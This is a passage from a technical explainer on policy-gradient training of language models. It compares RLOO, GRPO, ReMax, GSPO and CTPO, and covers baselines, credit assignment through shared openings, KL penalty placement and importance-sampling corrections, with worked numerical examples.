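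*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) develops a related unbiased estimator that never draws the same answer twice, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought the leave-one-out baseline to language-model alignment in 2024, and reported that it beat both PPO and DPO on preference data. For $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the gradient estimate is

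$$g = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

"Back to Basics" compares RLOO's baseline to a value function without parameters, which the trainer re-estimates at every training step. Unlike PPO's value network, the baseline estimates the value of the prompt alone.

### One training step

For each prompt, a step of RLOO goes as follows:

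1. Sample $k$ responses independently from the current policy.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model or answer checker to get $r_i$.
3. For each response, add up the log-ratios of its tokens, multiply the sum by $\beta$, and subtract the result from the score: $R_i = r_i - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$.
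4. Subtract the average of the other $k - 1$ total rewards from $R_i$ to get the advantage $A_i$.
5. Move the parameters along $g$, which gives every token of response $i$ the weight $A_i / k$.
6. Discard the responses and sample new ones from the updated policy.

Step 3 includes the KL penalty in the single reward, so the reward depends on the parameters. The derivation of REINFORCE left out this dependence, but the trainer can still treat $R_i$ as a fixed number, because differentiating the penalty would only add the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ to the gradient, and this term is zero by the baseline proof above.

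Combining the penalty and the score into one reward for the whole response discards some information. Suppose a response scores 2.0, its log-ratios add up to 8, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The total reward is then $2.0 - 0.4 = 1.6$. Even if one odd phrase accounts for 6 of the 8, every token's reward includes the full deduction of 0.4. The reward model's score can't be divided among tokens, but the penalty can, because each token's log-ratio is known. A token can't affect the penalties of the tokens before it, so PPO leaves them out of that token's advantage, while RLOO includes them. Including them adds noise but no bias, because they are already fixed when the model picks the token and so act as a baseline.

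### An example with four responses

Suppose the policy answers the problem about the discounted shirts four times, the first and last answers are correct, and the KL penalty is zero.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

The advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. There is also a shorter way to compute them. Let $\bar R$ be the average over the whole group, including response $i$. The other rewards add up to $k \bar R - R_i$, so

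$$A_i = R_i - \frac{k \bar R - R_i}{k - 1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big).$$

Here $\bar R$ is 0.5, and $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 0.5 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. So including a response's own score in the baseline breaks the independence condition but is harmless in this case, because it shrinks the gradient by a factor of $(k-1)/k$ without changing its direction. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient.

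A response's advantage depends on the scores of the others in its group. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used RLOO to train models on mathematics, sampling 32 responses to each of two prompts per update. A correct answer earned 100, a wrong answer in the required format earned 10, and anything else earned 0. If half of a group earns 10 and the other half earns 0, a wrong but well-formatted answer has an advantage of about +5. If half the group is correct and the rest earn 10, the same answer has an advantage of about −46. The policy can therefore learn the format early on and still be pushed towards correct answers later.

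If all responses in a group earn the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With right-or-wrong scores, no KL penalty and four responses, this happens one time in eight when the model answers the prompt correctly half the time, and about two times in three when it answers correctly 90% of the time.

Larger groups make this rarer and also make the baseline more accurate. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $v$, the advantage has variance $v\,k/(k-1)$, which is $2v$ for two responses, $1.33v$ for four and $1.03v$ for 32. The variance would still be $v$ if the average reward were known exactly, so a few responses already provide most of a baseline's benefit. Beyond that, more responses help mainly because the gradient averages over more of them. However, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) identifies generating responses as a major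 contributor to training cost across model scales.

### Credit through shared openings

Methods that compare responses within a group cannot tell which tokens in a single response were responsible for its score. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, as reliably reinforcing or suppressing entire responses without identifying the responsible tokens. But an update adds up the whole group, and several responses may begin with the same words, so the combined update can still treat some tokens differently from others.

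Suppose all four answers to the shirts problem start with the correct price before the discount. The two correct answers then calculate a discount of 6 dollars, in the same words, and the two wrong ones calculate 60 cents. All four answers end with differently worded lines.

| Part of the text | Responses containing it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the discount | All four | 0 |
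| Discount of 6 dollars | 1 and 4 | +4/3 |
| Discount of 60 cents | 2 and 3 | −4/3 |
| Last line of a correct answer | One | +2/3 |
| Last line of a wrong answer | One | −2/3 |

No single response contains this information, but the sum credits the correct discount, penalises the wrong one and leaves the price alone. In general, if a set $S$ of $n$ responses shares an opening, and these responses have an average reward of $\bar R_S$, the advantages on that opening add up to

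$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = \frac{k}{k-1}\; n\, \big(\bar R_S - \bar R\big).$$

The average $\bar R_S$ estimates the value of the opening because it averages the scores of the responses that continue from it. RLOO gets such estimates incidentally, when responses happen to share an opening, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues obtain them deliberately by restarting the model from partial solutions.

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove the corresponding result for GRPO in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, not just its result. Theirs splits each response at the points where it diverges from others in its group, and gives each piece the average reward of all the responses that share it. Training GRPO with these step rewards produces exactly the same loss as using a single reward per response. The proof assumes that the trainer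 makes one update per batch and weights all tokens in the group equally, without dividing by the length of each response. RLOO as described above meets both conditions.

The theorem only regroups the terms of a sum, so it gives the algorithm no new information. The hidden step rewards are also cruder than true step-level advantages, because they compare each opening with the average for the prompt, not with the step before it. A routine subtraction after the wrong discount is therefore still penalized in full, although the error came earlier. Once a response differs from all the others, its remaining tokens all have the same weight.

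The amount of this credit depends on how much the responses overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, one with groups of six responses and one with groups of 36. Only 12 of the 6,700 groups of six had no overlap, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. But two responses count as overlapping if they merely start with the same word, and these responses could run to 4,096 tokens, so the share of tokens in overlapping openings is more informative. That share rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, probably because the model's responses were becoming more alike. The implicit credit is therefore greatest late in training, when the policy has the least variety left to learn from.

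Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in this arrangement. In their example, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The third response is the best in the group, but the three that share its opening average only 0.33, below the group's 0.42. RLOO would give the shared opening a total of $0.7 - 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and so make the first part of the best response less likely. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of responses that share that token.

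In a toy task, a small model chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, all other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the remaining paths earned 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO never took the best path in any of five runs, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. On mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. An improvement from 33% to 37% on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, equals one more correct answer.

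It is debatable whether the original behaviour is a flaw in credit assignment. In the toy task, the first move on the best path was bad for a policy that usually went wrong afterwards, and the gradient of the expected reward correctly made that move less likely. The policy then settled at 0.7. This is a failure of exploration, and methods with perfect step-level advantages can fail this way too. Dividing by the number of shared responses helps in such cases, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

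### Two responses, and the link to DPO

With $k = 2$, each response is the other's baseline. The two advantages are $R_1 - R_2$ and $R_2 - R_1$, and the gradient estimate becomes

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_1 - R_2)\,\big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x) \big].$$

The bracket is the same difference of gradients that appears in DPO. If $y_1$ has the higher total reward and is also the preferred response, both methods move the parameters in the same direction for this pair. In both methods, the gradient terms for the words the two responses share at the start cancel. For a group of $k$ responses, the RLOO gradient is exactly the average of this expression over all the pairs in the group.

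The methods differ in the size of the step. In DPO, the coefficient on the bracket is $\beta\, \sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. In RLOO, it is half the difference in total reward. Since the total reward includes the KL penalty, and the penalty on a response is equal to its implicit reward, the coefficient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 - R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( r_1 - r_2 - m \big).$$

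RLOO therefore stops pushing a pair apart once the margin matches the difference between the scores. DPO has the same stopping point on average. A single preference label always pushes the pair further apart in the direction of the label, but annotators sometimes disagree. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model and prefer $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the average coefficient over many labels is

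$$\beta\, \big[ \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(m) \big],$$

which is also zero when $m = r_1 - r_2$. This is what one would expect, because both methods start from the same KL-penalised objective, and at its optimum the implicit rewards reproduce the differences between the true ones.

Away from that point, RLOO's coefficient grows faster with the difference in scores than DPO's does. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, a score difference of 1 gives RLOO a coefficient of 0.25 and DPO an average coefficient of 0.011. A difference of 5 gives 2.25 and 0.037. The absolute sizes matter little because the learning rate rescales them, but the larger difference multiplies RLOO's step by nine and DPO's by about three and a half. DPO's coefficient also can never exceed $\beta$, so a reward model that mistakenly gives one response an enormous score will disturb RLOO more.

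Several papers have drawn the same connection for GRPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the pairwise differences in DPO's. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the link to question the belief that GRPO needs large groups. They trained it with two responses per prompt and matched the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and over 70% less training time. With two responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, so the advantages show only which response was better, as DPO's preference labels do.

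GRPO and RLOO differ from offline DPO in where their pairs come from, so the subtitle of Wu and colleagues' paper, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", overstates the similarity. GRPO and RLOO draw their pairs from the current policy, so when the policy stops generating a kind of response, that kind also drops out of training. Offline DPO uses the same pairs throughout, and it keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response even after the policy would no longer generate it.

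### How ReMax and GRPO differ from RLOO

ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, also applies REINFORCE to the whole response. It samples one response and uses the score of the greedy response as the baseline. The greedy response is the text the policy writes when it takes the most probable token every time. Kool and colleagues had already included a greedy baseline among the alternatives in their travelling salesman experiments. The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the gradient remains unbiased. With right-or-wrong scores, the baseline is either 0 or 1, so a sampled response affects the gradient only if its score differs from the greedy response's. ReMax generates the greedy response only for its score, whereas RLOO trains on every response it samples and also uses each one in the baseline for the others.

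GRPO is closer to RLOO. It samples a group of responses and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)},$$

then maximises PPO's clipped objective with these advantages, minus a separate KL term.

| | RLOO | ReMax | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average of the other responses | Score of the greedy response | Average of the whole group |
| Includes the response's own score | No | No | Yes |
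| Divides by standard deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Clips the importance ratio | No | No | Yes |
| KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | Separate term in the loss |

As the rescaling identity showed, including the response's own score changes only the size of the step. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of $k$ responses with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, both methods move the policy along the average gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. RLOO multiplies this difference by $sf / (k(k-1))$, and GRPO by $\sqrt{sf}/k$. For a group of 16 with a single success, RLOO's factor is 23% of its value for an evenly split group, while GRPO's is 48%. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight than RLOO on prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solves, so its update departs from the gradient of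 the average reward.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains two later variants by what they do with the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to the factor $(k-1)/k$. DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. GRPO's original loss also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. These normalisations may not matter much in practice. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* that RLOO learned from fewer samples than GRPO, and they traced this to fresh responses rather than to the missing normalisations.

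Clipping is meant for training that makes several updates on one batch of responses. With a single update, the importance ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that even in PPO, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on preference data, and that removing it did no harm. For training on older responses, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) recommends regularising the policy's updates and choosing the data more actively.

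The KL term in GRPO acts on each token directly. If the reference model gives a token $u$ times the probability that the policy gives it, the penalty is $\beta\,(u - \log u - 1)$, and its gradient is $\beta\,(1 - u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. When the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, $u = 0.5$, and the penalty pushes the token's probability back down regardless of the rest of the response. Unlike RLOO, GRPO therefore doesn't spread the penalty for one odd phrase over the whole response.

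The change of placement also changes what the penalty measures. At a given point in the text, averaging GRPO's penalty gradient over the tokens the policy might choose gives

$$\beta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t)\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) = -\beta \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

which is the gradient of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the objective that RLOO and DPO share. RLOO's penalty is most severe when the policy writes something the reference model would hardly ever write. GRPO's is most severe when the policy stops writing something the reference model often would.

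## What theory says about the gradient when a response is one action

A method that gives every token in a response the same weight might seem to train the model in slightly the wrong direction. It doesn't, as long as training is on-policy, meaning that the responses come fresh from the current policy, and the only reward is a score at the end. Take a response with reward $R$ and a baseline $b$ for its prompt. Because the log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens,

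$$(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side is REINFORCE with the whole response as one action. The right side is REINFORCE with each token as an action, weighted by the reward still to come minus the baseline $b$. No reward arrives before the end, so that weight is $R - b$ for every token. The two sides are equal for each sampled response, so the two gradient estimates have the same average and the same noise.

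In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) uses this identity to correct his earlier statement that treating tokens as separate actions makes the gradient noisier. He adds that if reliable rewards arrived partway through a response, the token-level version would be less noisy, because it could leave out rewards that came before a token, which the token could not have affected. He thinks developers score whole answers because nobody has a good way to score individual tokens.

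RLOO therefore has the correct average gradient. What it gives up is the chance to estimate that gradient with less noise.

### When the true rewards belong to tokens

The equality above assumes that only the finished text earns a reward, which is an odd description of how people read. A reader may like the second sentence of an answer and dislike the fifth, whatever overall mark they give. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that this doesn't bias the gradient either. Their trajectory policy gradient theorem supposes that every token has a true but unknown reward $r_t$, and that the score of the response is the sum of these, $R = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$. The gradient of the expected total is then

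$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[R(y') \mid y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y'$ is any response that starts with the same $t$ tokens as $y$ and then continues freely. The formula contains only whole-response scores.

The correct weight for a token is the reward expected from that token onwards. The rewards of earlier tokens act as a baseline, like past KL penalties in RLOO, so adding them to the weight leaves the average gradient unchanged. Past and future rewards add up to the score of the response, so that score can serve as the weight for every token. Suppose an answer earns 1 for a correct fact in its first sentence and loses 1 for a rude last line. Training uses only the total, which is 0. But over many answers, those with the fact score 1 point higher on average than those without it, provided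 that rudeness is equally common in both groups, and training credits the fact for that difference.

When $\gamma = 1$, the assumption that the score is a sum doesn't rule out any score, because one can assign the whole score to the last token. But the score must still equal the total that the developer cares about. If a reward model overlooks the rude last line, the theorem guarantees an unbiased gradient only for a total that also overlooks it.

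Being unbiased is also a weak requirement. He and colleagues define an algorithm as capable of "token-level modeling" if its gradient estimate is correct on average, so RLOO and GRPO qualify however noisy their estimates are. Where the formula averages over all continuations of the first $t$ tokens, RLOO uses the score of the one continuation it sampled, which He and colleagues concede leaves "an apparent margin of error". They also expect PPO to beat RLOO and GRPO if its value network is good enough, so the theorem supports less than the paper's title suggests.

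### Where the noise comes from

The error of RLOO's weight has two sources, which become visible when one splits the weight into parts. Let $V_t$ be the expected reward just before token $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ the expected reward just after it. Then

$$R - b = (V_t - b) + (V_{t+1} - V_t) + (R - V_{t+1}).$$

The middle term is the advantage of the token. The first term reflects how well the response was going before the token, and the last reflects what happened after it. Neither affects the average gradient. For the failed solution to the shirts problem, where the model computes a 10% discount on $60 as $0.60, the split looks like this:

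| Step | Before the step | Due to the step | After the step | RLOO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts cost $60 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Discount of $0.60 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total of $59.40 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first step, the entire weight comes from an error that the model had not yet made.

An artificial example shows how this noise grows with length. Let a "response" be $T$ independent coin flips, where coin $t$ has its own parameter $\theta_t$, the log-odds of heads. All the coins start fair, and the reward is 1 if one particular coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of ½, the weight of a response is +½ or −½. The derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to $\theta_t$ is +½ if coin $t$ lands heads and −½ if it lands tails.

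For the coin that decides the reward, the two signs always agree, so its gradient is exactly ¼ in every sample. For any other coin, the signs are unrelated and the gradient is +¼ or −¼ with equal probability, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/16. The squared length of the true gradient is also 1/16. If the trainer averages over $N$ samples, the total variance of the irrelevant coins is

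$$\frac{T - 1}{16 N},$$

so about $T - 1$ samples are needed before the noise is no larger than the signal. That is 499 samples for 500 coins and 9,999 for 10,000. A method that knew the advantage of each coin would need only one, because the irrelevant coins would get a weight of zero.

RLOO can still learn something from 10,000-token answers with fewer than 10,000 responses. In the coin example, the relevant coin moves the right way in every sample, however many other coins there are. After 100 small updates, it has moved ten times as far as a typical irrelevant coin has drifted. This drift does little harm because each coin has its own parameter. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a random change to the probability of a comma can also change the probability of a number elsewhere. But sharing parameters also helps, since a model that learns to calculate a discount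 correctly in one answer can apply that skill in others.

Real tokens are also rarely like even coin flips. A two-way choice with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 contributes about 1/25 as much variance as an even one, so the number of uncertain tokens matters more than the total number of tokens. The coin flips are independent, whereas a wrong token in a solution changes which later tokens make sense.

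Sources differ on how fast the noise grows with response length. Jang gives a quadratic worst case, because $T$ tokens have $T(T-1)/2$ pairs whose gradients might be correlated. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth to a random walk, whose variance is proportional to the number of steps. The random walk is the more accurate comparison for responses sampled from the current model. A token's gradient term averages zero given the text before it, so the terms of different tokens are uncorrelated, even though they share parameters. When the model solves a problem half the time and the baseline is ½, the squared weight is always ¼, and the expected squared length of the gradient estimate is exactly ¼ of the sum of the expected squared lengths of the individual tokens' terms. At other success rates, the reward can introduce some correlation.

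### What a value estimate removes, and what it adds

A value network can reduce this noise by estimating $V_t$ at every token. When PPO's $\lambda$ is 1, this removes the first part of the split above. When $\lambda$ is 0, it also removes the last part, leaving only the advantage if the predictions are perfect.

At $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses the prediction only as a baseline. The prediction depends only on the text before the token, so an error in it adds noise to the gradient but no bias. At $\lambda = 0$, PPO also uses the prediction made after the token. That prediction depends on the token itself, so an error in it changes the average gradient. He and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the network's own mistakes, and note that it is worst early in training.

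In the coin example, suppose the value network wrongly rates heads on one irrelevant coin 0.1 higher than tails. At $\lambda = 0$, every sample then pushes that coin towards heads by 0.025. The bandit method pushes it ten times as hard, but in a random direction each time. After 100 samples, the steady pushes would have moved the coin about as far as the random ones, and after 10,000, about ten times as far. More data reduces noise relative to the signal, but it reduces this kind of bias only if the value network also learns from it.

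At the common setting of 0.95, the bias depends on how long an error lasts. If the network overrates a text for a single token, only 5% of the error reaches the weight of the token that caused it. If the network keeps overrating the text for the next 100 tokens, more than 99% of the error does. A confident but wrong claim would cause this longer kind of error if the network overrated the text until the final answer.

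Theory therefore favours PPO if its value network is accurate and RLOO if it isn't. Accurate predictions are hard to learn because each response's single score has to serve as the training target for all of its partial texts. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, He and colleagues think the network needs an especially good starting point. Alibaba's Qwen team has given up on value networks for its language models. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the computing resources they need and doubt that they stay reliable for longer responses. In the team's later *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) call it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to find a general and scalable way to train reliable value networks.

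Some of the noise can be removed without predicting values. The average reward is a convenient baseline but usually not the least noisy one. As Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain, the best single baseline for a prompt gives more weight to responses with large gradients:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}.$$

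Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, so if they also tend to score higher, the best baseline is above the average reward. Li and colleagues use a separate baseline for each token position, weighting each response by how much gradient its tokens have accumulated up to that point. They estimate the accumulated gradient from the token probabilities, with almost no extra computation. In their experiments, groups of four responses performed as well as groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens.

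This baseline varies from token to token, but it doesn't assign credit the way a value network does. It depends on the position and on how uncertain the model was in each response, so it doesn't measure whether a particular partial solution is likely to succeed. It also includes the response's own reward. In RLOO, including that reward would only rescale the gradient, but with unequal weights it introduces a small bias, which is largest for small groups.

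### Responses from a slightly different policy

Everything so far assumes that the responses come from exactly the policy being trained, but in practice they often don't. Developers commonly split a large batch of responses into several parts and update the policy after each one, so the policy has changed by the time it trains on the last part. Some systems also generate new responses while training continues. Even RLOO, which makes one update and then discards its responses, is usually slightly off-policy. Han and Hu point out that separate programs generate the text and compute the gradients, and that differences in their arithmetic produce slightly different probabilities for the same model.

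The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by its importance ratio. Here the choice of action makes a difference. If the response is the action, the ratio is a product over tokens,

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This ratio gives the correct gradient on average, but small differences at each token multiply. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance $\delta$, the variance of the response ratio is $(1 + \delta)^T - 1$. For example, $\delta = 0.001$ means that a token's probability typically changes by about 3%. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by 1 plus the response ratio's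 variance to estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted samples.

| Tokens per response | Variance of the response ratio | What 1,024 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | About 930 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | About 380 |
| 10,000 | About 22,000 | Less than one |

At 10,000 tokens, nearly all responses have a weight close to zero, and a rare response with an enormous weight dominates the gradient.

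PPO and GRPO treat each token as an action and multiply its gradient term by its own ratio $w_t$, which stays close to 1. The resulting gradient is for a surrogate objective, which resembles the true one only while the two policies are close. The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains that the token ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose this token, but not for the chance that it would have written different text before the token or would continue differently afterwards.

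Han and Hu point out that a small enough step on the surrogate improves on the policy that generated the responses, which may differ from the policy being trained. If the generating policy was worse, because of the arithmetic differences or because it was out of date, the updated policy can beat it and still be worse than the policy the trainer started with.

### How good the token-level surrogate is

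The later Qwen paper, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justifies the token-level surrogate as a first-order approximation. If each token ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small, then

$$\prod_{t} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t,$$

and replacing the product with the sum turns the response-level gradient into the token-level one. The approximation drops products such as $\delta_1 \delta_2$, which are tiny individually, but a long response has very many of them. If all ratios are 1.001, the product for 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. For 1,000 tokens the figures are 2.7 and 2, and for 10,000 they are about 22,000 and 11. So it isn't enough for each token ratio to be close to 1. The deviations must also be small in total.

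*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that the largest possible gap between the two gradients for a response grows exponentially with the sum of $|\log w_t|$ over its tokens. This is a worst case. In practice, the ratios fall on both sides of 1, and much of the gap is random and averages out over samples. The rest comes from systematic differences in what the two policies write before and after a token.

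The Qwen team tested the approximation on a 30-billion-parameter model, with right-or-wrong scores on 4,096 mathematics problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated text at a lower numerical precision than they used for training, to make the probabilities computed in generation and training differ more. With one update per batch, plain REINFORCE with token ratios was the most stable and reached the best scores. Without the ratios, training quickly collapsed, although the only mismatch was numerical. Dividing each response's gradient by its length kept training stable but lowered final performance. With two or more updates per batch, they also needed clipping to prevent collapse.

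These runs all gave every token in a response the same advantage. The experiments therefore support correcting for the mismatch token by token, but they do not show whether tokens should also have separate advantages.

### GSPO and the cumulative ratio

Five months earlier, the same team had argued against token ratios. GSPO, the method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, starts from the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". It replaces GRPO's token ratios with a single ratio per response,

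$$s(y) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO multiplies all token gradients in the response by $s(y)$, and clips whole responses where GRPO clips individual tokens.

The root keeps the ratio stable, but it also removes most of the correction. If the current policy is 148 times as likely to write a 10,000-token response as the old one was, $s(y)$ is only 1.0005. GSPO's weights are therefore almost equal, and its clipping probably matters more than its ratio. Yao et al. similarly find that clipping is much more important than importance sampling in GRPO. GSPO's clipping limits in the Qwen experiments were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Because of the root, these limits are looser for longer responses. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when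 it becomes about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token response when it becomes about 55 times as likely.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues' argument against GRPO is also weaker than it looks. They object that a token ratio can't correct for a change in the distribution of next tokens because it uses only one sample from that distribution. But a response ratio also uses only one sample, from the distribution of responses, and both corrections work only on average over a batch.

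GSPO still trained better than GRPO in their experiments, reaching higher scores with the same computation. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same text had changed, which made individual token probabilities jump. GRPO needed an extra technique that reuses the old choice of subnetworks. GSPO didn't, because such jumps barely change an average over a whole response. This is a good practical reason to use GSPO for these models, but it is little evidence about credit assignment, because both methods give all tokens in a response the same advantage. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating the entire reasoning trace as a single unit and divides it into segments.

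Zhang and colleagues propose a ratio between the two extremes, which for token $t$ is the product of the token ratios from the start of the response through $t$. This corrects for the earlier text but leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which average 1 and would mainly add noise. In a 1,000-token response with $\delta = 0.001$, the ratio at token 100 has a sixteenth of the variance of the full response ratio.

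The authors prove that this gives an unbiased gradient if each token has its true advantage under the current policy. Their algorithm, CTPO, doesn't have these advantages and uses the score of the whole response, as GRPO does. That score depends on a continuation by the old policy, so part of the mismatch remains:

| Ratio applied to token $t$ | This token | Text before it | Text after it | Spread of the ratio |
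|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Grows exponentially with length |
| Cumulative, up to $t$ | Corrected | Corrected | Not corrected | Grows exponentially with position |
| Token only | Corrected | Not corrected | Not corrected | Small |
| GSPO's geometric mean | Not exactly | Not exactly | Not exactly | Very small |

CTPO scored higher than the alternatives on four mathematics competitions in which models could run code. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 54.6%, GSPO 55.5% and CTPO 58.8%. Most of CTPO's improvement over GSPO came from widening its clipping limits for later tokens, which it does because the cumulative ratio drifts further from 1 as the text gets longer. With fixed limits it averaged 55.7%, so the new ratio itself contributed little. About three quarters of the gain from the wider limits came from a single competition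 with 30 problems.

### Doing without the ratio, and clipping it

Yao et al. offer a justification for off-policy training without an importance ratio. They start from a condition that also underlies DPO, which is that at the optimum, the implicit rewards of two responses differ by as much as their true rewards. Taking one gradient step to reduce squared violations of this condition, with the current policy as the reference, gives REINFORCE with a group-average baseline. The derivation makes no assumption about where the responses came from.

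It doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Repeated steps on an unbalanced set of responses can settle on a poor policy, so Yao et al. recommend limiting each update, for instance by clipping. The collapse of the Qwen runs without ratios fits this advice. Those runs made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect, and nothing else limited the updates.

Han and Hu analyse a side effect of clipping. A baseline normally adds no bias, because the gradient terms it multiplies average to zero. Once a trainer clips the importance ratios, that average is no longer zero. With one ratio per response, this average is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels because the advantages in a group add up to zero. With one ratio per token, it depends on the text so far. If it tends to differ between good and bad responses, it doesn't cancel, and the gradient is biased even for the surrogate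 objective.

The remedy is to subtract the average clipped term at each position. The model's probabilities for every possible next token are enough to compute this average, but computing it over all possible responses would be infeasible. Han and Hu recommend this centring for methods that clip token ratios, which would include GRPO, and consider it unnecessary for RLOO with response ratios.

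## What theory says about finding good tokens from whole-response feedback

An unbiased gradient estimate becomes accurate with enough responses, but it may need more than anyone can collect. The number depends on how much a trainer can infer about the parts of a response from a judgement of the whole. With unlimited data, the trainer would know the reward of every possible response to a prompt, and could average those rewards to get the value of every partial response, then subtract neighbouring values to get the advantage of every token. A real training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the trained model has to generalise from those to the rest.

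### DPO, derived one token at a time

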